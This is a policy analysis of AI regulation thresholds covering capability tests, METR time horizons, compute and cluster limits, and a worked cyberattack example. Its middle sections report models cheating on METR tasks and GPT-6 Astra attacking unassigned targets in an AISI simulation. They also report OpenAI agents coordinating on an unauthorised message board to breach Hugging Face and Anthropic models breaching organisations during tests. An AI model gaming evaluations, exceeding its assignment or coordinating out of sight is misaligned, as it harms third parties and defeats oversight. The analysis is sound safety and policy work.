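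Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events made the programme voluntary in name only. It cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

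The think tank's claim about pressure is plausible, since OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its whole market for two models. But the export controls can't have been a punishment for refusing the new programme, because the government had not finished designing it by 12 June. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its stronger point is that Congress should require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

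The directive also responded to a different measurement from the one in the order. A cyber benchmark measures what a model can do, while a jailbreak shows that a safeguard has failed. A strong model with good safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one that anyone can jailbreak. A threshold should therefore state whether testers leave the safeguards on.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the government had no duty to release results or name the participants, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said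 the company had submitted Astra. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers.

Keeping the benchmark secret serves a purpose. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that a public benchmark could reveal which attacks the government can and can't detect. It would also let developers train their models to do well or badly on particular questions. But Hickok points out that smaller companies and researchers can't tell where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role.

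Officials could keep the test questions secret and still make other parts of the process public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests starting with a public test of computing power or general capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and then running the classified tests. For private audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing redacted summaries and giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. An NSA reviewer could do the same, for example by letting a developer's cleared staff check that the agency tested the right version of the model with working tools.

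The NSA's interests make outside checks more valuable. Defense One (2026) reports that the agency is already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which is in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military uses of its models. The NSA might still judge fairly, but nobody outside the government can confirm that it does.

Foreign testers could provide a second measurement. But in late September, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported, citing Politico, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US officials had tested them. AISI had tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1.

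The administration also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the companies agreed to adopt controls covering biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. The accord covers more subjects than the order, but it applies to the companies that signed it, not to models that reach a measured level. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

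### One model, several measurements

Even a public threshold can be hard to apply if a model's score depends heavily on how it is tested. The evaluation group METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR obtained three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

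| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

If a law covered models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours (a working week), GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the strictest scoring and covered under the other two.

Suppose that in 20 attempts at a long task, a model succeeds honestly eight times, fails six times and cheats six times. Its success rate is 40 percent if testers count cheating as failure (8 ÷ 20), 57 percent if they leave those attempts out (8 ÷ 14), and 70 percent if they count cheating as success (14 ÷ 20). The model misses a 50 percent pass mark only if cheating counts as failure.

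The time horizon magnifies these differences. METR finds it by fitting a curve to successes on tasks of different lengths, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

The odds of success on a task are (h ÷ t)^k, where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 0.5, doubling those odds at every length would make the time horizon four times as long. A modest disagreement about scoring can therefore lead to a very large disagreement about the time horizon.

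None of the three scoring rules is right for every purpose. A model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving these attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If the model cheated by breaking into the testing software, the break-in is evidence of a skill that a cyber threshold should count.

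METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its current set has too few long tasks. Two of the three values exceed 16 hours. The sensible response is to fix the shortcuts and test again with longer tasks. A law could require this whenever the choice of scoring rule determines whether a model is covered, with temporary safeguards until the new result arrives.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's tools and memory. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well models handle unfamiliar interactive environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

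A legal threshold of 80 percent would cover Astra under one harness but not the other. The foundation compares models using the standard harness because a common harness makes it easier to tell which model is better. But someone who wants to misuse a model will use the best harness available. If a safety rule counted only the standard result, a developer could stay below the threshold and sell the better harness separately.

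A regulator who wants to limit what people can do should therefore test the strongest combination of model and software that those people could plausibly get. This raises the cost of testing, and the result can change when someone writes better software. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A capability result could likewise expire when a new harness, tool or major update appears.

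### Does a high score mean more harm?

A model may pass a difficult test without making a real attack much more likely. Most capability tests provide evidence only about the chance of success under test conditions, and not about the other three terms in the earlier formula for expected harm (holders, attempts and damage).

For biology, the most direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). They assigned 153 novices to work on a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was completing the core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

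The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but the trial also can't rule out a substantial benefit. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the success rate. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 22 percent, more than three times the rate without it. Detecting a doubling equally reliably would require around 640 people.

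AI may have helped modestly on individual tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a reduction and a large increase.

This trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models had not turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence about late 2026, because much stronger models have come out since. It also tested novices, so it is relevant to High and CB-1 but provides little evidence about expert teams, the main concern of CB-2. Regulators who relied on such trials alone would always be judging models that developers had already replaced.

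Cyberattacks are easier to simulate because the simulated network can use the same software as a real one. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to do the same work. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

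AISI's result shows that the model could complete a long attack, but not how much damage such a model would do. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The consequences of a break-in also depend on the victim. A small firm might lose a few days' work, whereas the same attack on a hospital could kill people.

In September, The Next Web reported on a later AISI test, also in a simulation, of a version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, by tampering with software those targets relied on. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 6.3 percent. If models sometimes attack without instructions, counting malicious users will underestimate the number of attempted attacks.

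This has also happened outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

These incidents show that some of the measured ability works against real targets. They also show a weakness in rules that take effect only at release, because the harm occurred while the companies were still testing. A capability evaluation can itself be dangerous, so developers need secure conditions before they know the result. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, which addresses this problem if the company suspects the ability early enough.

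But a few incidents aren't enough to estimate the missing terms in the calculation. To estimate a success rate, a regulator would need to know how many similar tests ended without a breach, and companies mostly disclose the ones that ended in a breach. The damage in these incidents also came from accidental attacks, while a criminal would choose more valuable targets. A mandatory record of serious attempts, including unsuccessful ones, would be much more useful than a list of notable breaches.

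### Absolute and relative levels

The company levels are absolute thresholds because they describe a fixed ability that doesn't change when other models improve. A relative threshold, such as the one-year cut-off that Brundage and colleagues use, changes as the best available models improve. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the EU AI Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models.

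The next table compares them using METR's time horizon, assuming that the best model's time horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, roughly the pace in several estimates from 2026. A model one year behind then has an eighth of the leader's time horizon. The absolute threshold is 16 hours, assuming that serious harm becomes possible at that level.

| Years from the start | Best model | Absolute threshold | Relative threshold (one year behind) |
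|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 | 128 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 2 | 1,024 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |

At the start, the relative threshold covers harmless models with time horizons of two hours. After two years, it misses a model at 100 hours, six times the level at which harm became possible. An absolute threshold is therefore better for a danger that depends on reaching a certain skill, such as making a known weapon. The relative threshold stops covering older models just as more people become able to run them.

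Defences can weaken this argument. If software owners use each new model to find and repair flaws, an attacker with last year's model may achieve little, and the level of cyber skill that is dangerous will rise as frontier models improve. But owners who are slow to repair their software, as hospitals and small local utilities often are, remain exposed to the older model. Biological defences such as vaccines usually take even longer.

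As with compute, a relative threshold is more useful for early warning of new dangers. A regulator could use it to decide which models to examine, then use absolute thresholds to decide what safeguards they need. A model that passed an absolute threshold would stay covered even after newer models overtook it.

A threshold defined relative to the best model needs a carefully chosen margin. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Taken literally, this could exclude a model that scores one point below the leader. Including models up to a year behind the best one avoids that problem, but if progress slowed sharply, models from many developers might qualify. A competitor's release could also move a developer into or out of the category even if the developer's own product hadn't changed.

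Regulators may not know how good the best model is. The America First Policy Institute says leading companies had undisclosed models about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. If a relative threshold covered models within one year of those undisclosed models, it would cover public models only up to ten months behind the best public one. If it were measured from the public frontier instead, companies could affect everyone's obligations by delaying a release. A relative threshold therefore needs confidential reports on models that companies use only internally, with a common test and harness so that the regulator can compare them.

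## Thresholds on chips, running copies and computing budgets

Capability evaluations usually give a single model a fixed computing budget, but someone with a lot of hardware can run thousands of copies of that model, or let it work on one problem for much longer than the testers did. A regulator can measure this capacity by the hardware someone holds (counted in chips or as a cluster's combined FLOP/s), the number of copies running at once, or the inference compute used on one task, usually counted in tokens or dollars.

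### How many copies a cluster can run

Hardware limits both the number of copies and the budget for each task. Suppose someone has 1,000 H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model whose parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. *The Closing Window* gives about that size for the top models with public parameters. The estimate also needs some assumptions:

- The model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, so a token takes about 80 billion operations.
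- The chips reach 10 percent of their top speed when they generate text.
- Each copy writes 20 tokens a second and needs 5 gigabytes of memory for the text it is working on.

A copy here means one agent or conversation running at the same time as others. Many copies can share one stored set of parameters.

The chips' arithmetic speed would allow about 1.2 million tokens a second (1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.1 ÷ 80 billion), enough for 62,000 copies, but memory allows far fewer. The parameters don't fit on one chip, so the operator has to link chips into groups. A group of 16 has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, of which the parameters leave 280 free, enough for 56 copies. The cluster has 62 such groups, so it can run about 3,500 copies. If the chips are linked in groups of 64 instead, the parameters take up a smaller share of the memory, so the same cluster can run about 12,400 copies.

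The number of chips therefore limits the number of copies but doesn't determine it. A rule that counted copies would also have to account for their speed, since 1,000 copies at 20 tokens a second generate as many tokens as 500 at 40. Total tokens per day would be harder to manipulate than the number of copies.

The budget for one task depends on the same hardware. At 20 tokens a second, a copy writes about 1.7 million tokens a day. Using more than that on one task within a day takes several copies, which leaves fewer for other tasks.

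Training a model takes much more hardware than running it. *The Closing Window* says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. On the assumptions above, a developer that trained a model on 100,000 H100s could use the same chips to run between 350,000 and 1.3 million copies as soon as training ended.

### Many weak attempts in place of a strong one

If every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then with n attempts:

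chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. The weaker model would almost never reach the earlier pass mark of three successes in ten, so a threshold on measured capability would exempt it. But if one success is enough to do the harm, someone running 300 copies of the weaker model is nearly as dangerous as someone running ten copies of the stronger one.

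| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small chances, the number of attempts is about 3 ÷ p, so a model a tenth as reliable needs ten times as many.

Real attempts often aren't independent. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that the model has a 1 percent chance against every network, or that it always breaks into one network in a hundred and never into the others. In the second case, 300 attempts on the same network are no better than one.

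Defenders can also lower the odds by reacting to failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out of the network for good. The chance of success is then at most 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 percent, however many attempts the attacker makes. But if 300 copies attack at the same moment, the defender may not react in time, and the chance could again be close to 95 percent. So the number of copies running at once can matter even when the total number of attempts stays the same.

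Repetition also requires a way to recognise success. A hacker can tell when a password works, but someone with 300 designs for a poison, only one of which would work, still has to find out which one.

The formula sometimes underestimates the chance of success, because one attempt can build on another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made in the same system.

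### Repeated attempts at 68 mathematics problems

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a mathematics benchmark published by Adamczewski and Bloom in September 2026, gives some of the clearest data on repeated attempts. It tested five AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

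Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with more money or a different setup. Across all attempts, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Together these are 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7.3 percent. If that rate had applied to every problem, the formula would predict about 13 solved problems instead of five. The successes were concentrated in a few problems, two of which Astra solved every time. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the extra attempts were unsystematic and don't count as a score.

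The 172 failures don't prove that the other problems are beyond Astra. Most of these problems had only two to five attempts each, and the data are consistent with an average success rate as high as 1.7 percent. If the rate were that high on every problem, 200 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release, but that doesn't show whether Astra would have solved them with more attempts.

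The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, and some of the gain came from bigger budgets rather than repetition. Astra disproved problem 1 during the original run because the testers had metered its spending at an older model's prices and accidentally let it exceed the $300 limit. They left that result out of the score because it had cost $405, but with a $500 limit Astra would have scored three.

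These runs show how success depends on repetition and budget. They provide no evidence about harm, because no defender responds to a failed attempt on a conjecture and a checked proof harms nobody.

### Longer attempts in cyber tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token limit per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks became solvable only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

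The token budget has a large effect on measured time horizons. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which uses an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's 50 percent, the horizon for the leading models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A law with a threshold of 8 hours would exempt these models if they were tested with the smaller budget and cover them if they were tested with the larger one.

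AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for some comparisons because, without it, the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. That justifies the limit for a researcher tracking progress, but not for a regulator who wants to know what an attacker could do.

The best way to divide a budget between long and short attempts depends on the task. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. By the formula, 25 separate attempts with 2 million tokens each would use the same total and have a 72 percent chance of at least one success, so short attempts look much better in this example. But in AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on a corporate network, no tested model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens, so 25 short attempts would all fail.

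*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches more systematically. Separate attempts helped most with expert-knowledge and medical questions, which a model answers without tools. They helped least on jobs such as software engineering, where the model's earlier steps change the environment it works in. Breaking into a network is usually this kind of job, so more copies may not compensate for a limit on how long each one can work.

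Some tasks benefit little from more compute of any kind. On a set of difficult medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

Inference compute can also make up for less training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although the paper reports a ratio of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The substitution has limits, because scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens.

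Someone who uses a weaker model in this way on a fixed cluster can therefore attempt only a fourteenth or a twenty-fifth as many tasks at once, unless the weaker model needs much less compute to run. A limit on hardware can partly compensate for a training threshold that misses some capable models.

Like AISI's simulated attack, these tests measure completed tasks rather than damage. They also don't measure how many people would pay for larger budgets to attack someone, though a price of $10 a run would hardly deter anyone who wanted to.

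### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The best-documented case of many copies doing harm is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

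These agents were not making independent attempts. One designed a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds were using it within hours. Having more agents may still have made the discovery more likely, since only one had to make it. If each of 1,200 agents had a one-in-1,200 chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 63 percent.

A single capable agent might have found the method anyway and taken everything of value. We can't tell from the investigation, because it had no comparison group with fewer agents. It also didn't cover the extent of the security breach, so it doesn't link the 700 agents to an amount of damage.

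No published study appears to vary the number of copies and measure the damage. Researchers could run 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies against the same simulated company, with people defending it, and record how many machines and files the agents reached. They could then repeat the test with the same total number of tokens each time, to separate the effect of more copies from that of a larger total budget. Until someone does this, the evidence for a limit on copies is weaker than the evidence for magazine limits, which is at least based on real attacks with recorded deaths.

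### The 10²⁰ FLOP/s reporting line

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough connections between its machines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At 989 trillion operations per second each, about 101,000 H100s are needed for a cluster to reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The chip performs operations on 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the cluster needs only about half as many chips if its owner counts those operations instead. A rule in FLOP/s therefore has to specify the length of the numbers in bits.

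The cluster threshold fits the order's other threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP for training a model. At 40 percent of its top speed, a cluster at the threshold would finish such a training run in 29 days. A cluster half as large would take about two months and would not have required a report, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite 10²⁰ FLOP/s as an example of a clear trigger. They accept that memory speed and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can do, but they consider these measures too complex and variable for a trigger and would use them in later checks.

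That is reasonable for training, but FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many copies a cluster can run. The H20 is much slower than the H100 but has 96 gigabytes of memory. On the earlier assumptions, 1,000 H20s in groups of 16 could run about 6,700 copies, nearly twice as many as the same number of H100s. A regulator concerned about the number of running copies could set a second trigger on total memory, which is easy to calculate from manufacturers' specifications.

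The old reporting line is also far too high to detect a group of agents like the one in July. Running 1,200 copies would take only about 100 to 350 H100s on the same assumptions. (OpenAI's internal model may need much more or less memory than the model in the estimate.)

### Treaty drafts with much lower limits

Some proposals would set the cluster threshold thousands of times lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt dangerous advances until AI development could continue without such risks. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and oversight for those above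 10²² FLOP, and separately ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

To enforce these limits, states would move larger clusters into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips so that none went elsewhere. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar proposal. The book suggests that monitoring might begin above eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, which would together cost about $240,000.

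Eight H100s at 40 percent of top speed perform about 10²³ operations in a year. They would pass MIRI's oversight threshold in about five weeks, but would need ten years to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which training is banned. A single unmonitored cluster of this size is therefore of little use for prohibited training at present.

The margin would shrink as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then after two years eight chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about a year. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The MIRI proposal would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Without such restrictions, a cluster limit would have to be lowered often, and each reduction would bring more ordinary owners under the rule.

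The proposals would still let people run existing models, on the assumption that these aren't catastrophically dangerous. *The Closing Window* argues that if someone trained a model that was, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it. They couldn't rely on the developer to delete the model, because nobody could verify that every copy was gone. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, so they could run about 28 copies of a model like the one above if the owner compressed its parameters to 500 gigabytes. A threshold of eight chips is therefore too high to contain a model that is dangerous in small numbers, though it may be low enough to prevent dangerous training.

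### Small clusters working together

The strongest technical objection is distributed training, in which several clusters in different places train one model over the internet. On the figures above, ten clusters of eight H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if they lost no time exchanging data. The 80 chips would cost about $2.4 million, and no single cluster would exceed the limit. Time lost exchanging data would raise the cost, but perhaps not enough to stop a determined company or state.

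*The Closing Window* replies that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their size. Many distributed methods keep a full copy of the model at each site, and standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so eight H100s could train a model of at most about 40 billion parameters this way. Governments could also lower the size limit, ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, or use intelligence agencies to find hidden projects. The paper concedes that competent opponents might disguise the transfers and that a lower limit would make tracking more intrusive.

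These replies are much weaker for running models than for training them. Separate copies can work on separate targets without exchanging data, so if each copy runs on eight chips, 125 clusters of eight chips can run as many copies as one cluster of 1,000. A regulator who wants to limit the number of copies has to count all the chips that one person or company controls, wherever they are. Export rules that cap shipments by country face a similar problem when users rent chips abroad.

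### Rented computing, privacy and ordinary business

Someone who owns no chips can rent them, or pay a developer for access to a model that is already running. This helps the regulator in some ways, because the provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut them off. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and that governments keep a registry of chips.

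*Beyond Training* explains why such checks are harder for inference. A large training run usually involves one identifiable customer and a long contract. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many sent automatically by other programs. A customer could also spread its work across many accounts so that none reaches the threshold. Providers would then have to link accounts by payment details, network addresses or patterns of use, and would sometimes make mistakes.

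Monitoring inference also raises a more serious privacy problem than inspecting a training run, which reveals something about a company's methods. Individual requests may reveal a patient's illness or a lawyer's case. Providers could reduce the intrusion by reporting only how many tokens or chip-hours a customer used, but these totals don't show what the customer was doing. A bank answering customers' questions may use as many tokens as a criminal group attacking thousands of companies.

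This makes a low limit on running copies hard to justify. A retailer could easily need 1,200 copies for customer service, and a ban at that level would stop a lot of harmless work. A trigger would be more reasonable, especially if it depended on both the number of copies and what they could access. For example, providers might report groups of more than 1,000 agents that can run code and contact outside systems, but not a chat service of the same size.

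Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tracking the most advanced AI chips would have few effects on other kinds of computing because those chips are so specialised. An H100 costs about $30,000, and hardly anyone has one at home. But many universities and companies own more than eight, so their treaty would affect far more organisations than the 2023 reporting threshold did. Those organisations could still use monitored data centres, though this would cost them money and reduce their privacy.

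A dollar limit on inference for one task would be even less practical. AISI's cyber runs cost about as much as a lunch, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop ordinary programmers. Prices are also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, though the estimates vary widely. At that rate, work that costs $10 today would cost 14 cents in a year. Budgets are more useful as a condition of capability tests. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report results over a wide range of budgets instead of at a single one.

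*Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 possible methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference rely on technology already in commercial use, but it rates none of them adequate against a powerful state that runs the models itself. They are also much less effective when someone runs a public model on private hardware, because no provider checks the customer or counts the tokens.

Customer checks would not have covered the July attack either, because OpenAI was running its own agents. A rule on running copies would therefore have to apply to developers' internal work. Developers could be a good place to start, since there are few of them and they already keep records of what their agents do.

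## A worked example for AI-enabled cyberattack

Suppose a legislature wants to stop unskilled attackers from using AI to shut down essential services. It has to define that harm, choose a unit, compare threshold designs and write a clause. Many of the numbers this requires have not been measured, so the example uses invented ones, labelled as such, to show how the arithmetic works.

### The harm and the path to it

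The harm is a cyberattack on an essential service, such as electricity, water or hospital care, by people who could not have mounted it without AI. The attack has to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The figures come from Anthropic's draft federal bill, which mirrors California's SB 53, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

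Some companies define the danger in a similar way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes Microsoft's framework, which covers help that a model gives to attackers of low to medium skill, including in attacks on critical infrastructure. The AI company Magic is more specific. One of its criteria is that a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester can see from this which attacker, deadline and budget to assume, but not what counts as "substantial".

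The attackers first need access to a model. They use it to break into a utility's office network, move from there to the computers that control the equipment, and then do lasting damage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an unskilled group has a 50 percent chance of getting into the office network, a 40 percent chance of reaching the control computers from there, and a 5 percent chance of then doing lasting damage. Its chance of completing all three steps is the product of these, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 1 percent. A model that made the first break-in certain would raise this to only 2 percent, but a model that increased the chance of doing lasting damage in the final step from 5 to 50 percent would raise it to 10 percent.

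A test that covers only office networks could therefore miss the skill that matters most. AISI also tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and the model did not complete it. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, then asking experts how much a given test result should change each step of that estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) applies this kind of method to cybercrime and estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime damage. Nearly three-quarters of that increase would come from phishing, commodity malware, business fraud and ransomware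 against smaller firms.

Attacks on critical infrastructure add only about $7 million in expected damage a year, assuming 1.2 extra attempts a year, each with a 0.2 percent chance of success and $3 billion in damage if it succeeds. Anterola and colleagues describe all these inputs as their own illustrative assumptions, so neither total is a forecast. But the totals differ by a factor of more than 9,000, which shows how strongly the estimate depends on the definition of the harm.

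### Scoring the units

A class rule could ban or license AI products sold for breaking into computer systems. A per-unit rule could restrict models that can carry out the attack, and a capacity rule could limit how much one customer runs.

The table scores these rules from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). Per-unit performance has two columns because a regulator could measure it by training compute or by a cyber test.

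| Question | Class: hacking products | Per-unit: training compute | Per-unit: cyber test | Capacity: one customer's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track the harm? | 0: general models can hack too | 1: loosely | 2: if the test includes industrial controls | 1: only when the model is dangerous |
| Can a regulator measure it before the harm? | 2: when the maker plans the product | 2: before training | 1: after training but before release | 1: only as the customer uses it |
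| Can outsiders verify it? | 1: makers can dispute the purpose | 1: from chip rental records | 2: a second laboratory can repeat it | 1: from the provider's logs |
| Does it resist substitution? | 0: makers can relabel | 1: developers can distil or fine-tune | 1: users can add better tools later | 0: users can open more accounts |
| Does it keep its meaning? | 2: the purpose stays the same | 0: training gets more efficient | 1: real defences change | 0: newer models do more per token |
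| Is it cheap for those it covers by mistake? | 0: security testers lose their tools | 1: they pay for a test | 1: they lose some customers | 1: heavy users need approval |

The scores are judgements, and adding them up would weight all six questions equally. A rule on hacking products does well on timing and durability, but it fails at the main task because it would not cover a general-purpose model such as Mythos Preview. The cyber test tracks the harm best, but testing every small model would waste money. A regulator can use training compute to choose which models to test, use the test to decide which of them need controls, and include a usage limit among those controls.

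### Three designs compared

In this invented population, a dangerous model is one that could take an unskilled group along the whole path.

| Training compute | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The total of 40 is plausible but already a little low. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 45 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2025 and 77 at the end of 2026. A dangerous model could also plausibly fall below 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then match an unimproved one trained with 10²⁶ or more.

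The test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 95 percent of harmless ones (also invented). The legislature considers three designs.

Design A controls every model above 10²⁶ FLOP without testing any of them. It therefore controls five dangerous models and seven harmless ones, but misses the one dangerous model below 10²⁶ FLOP.
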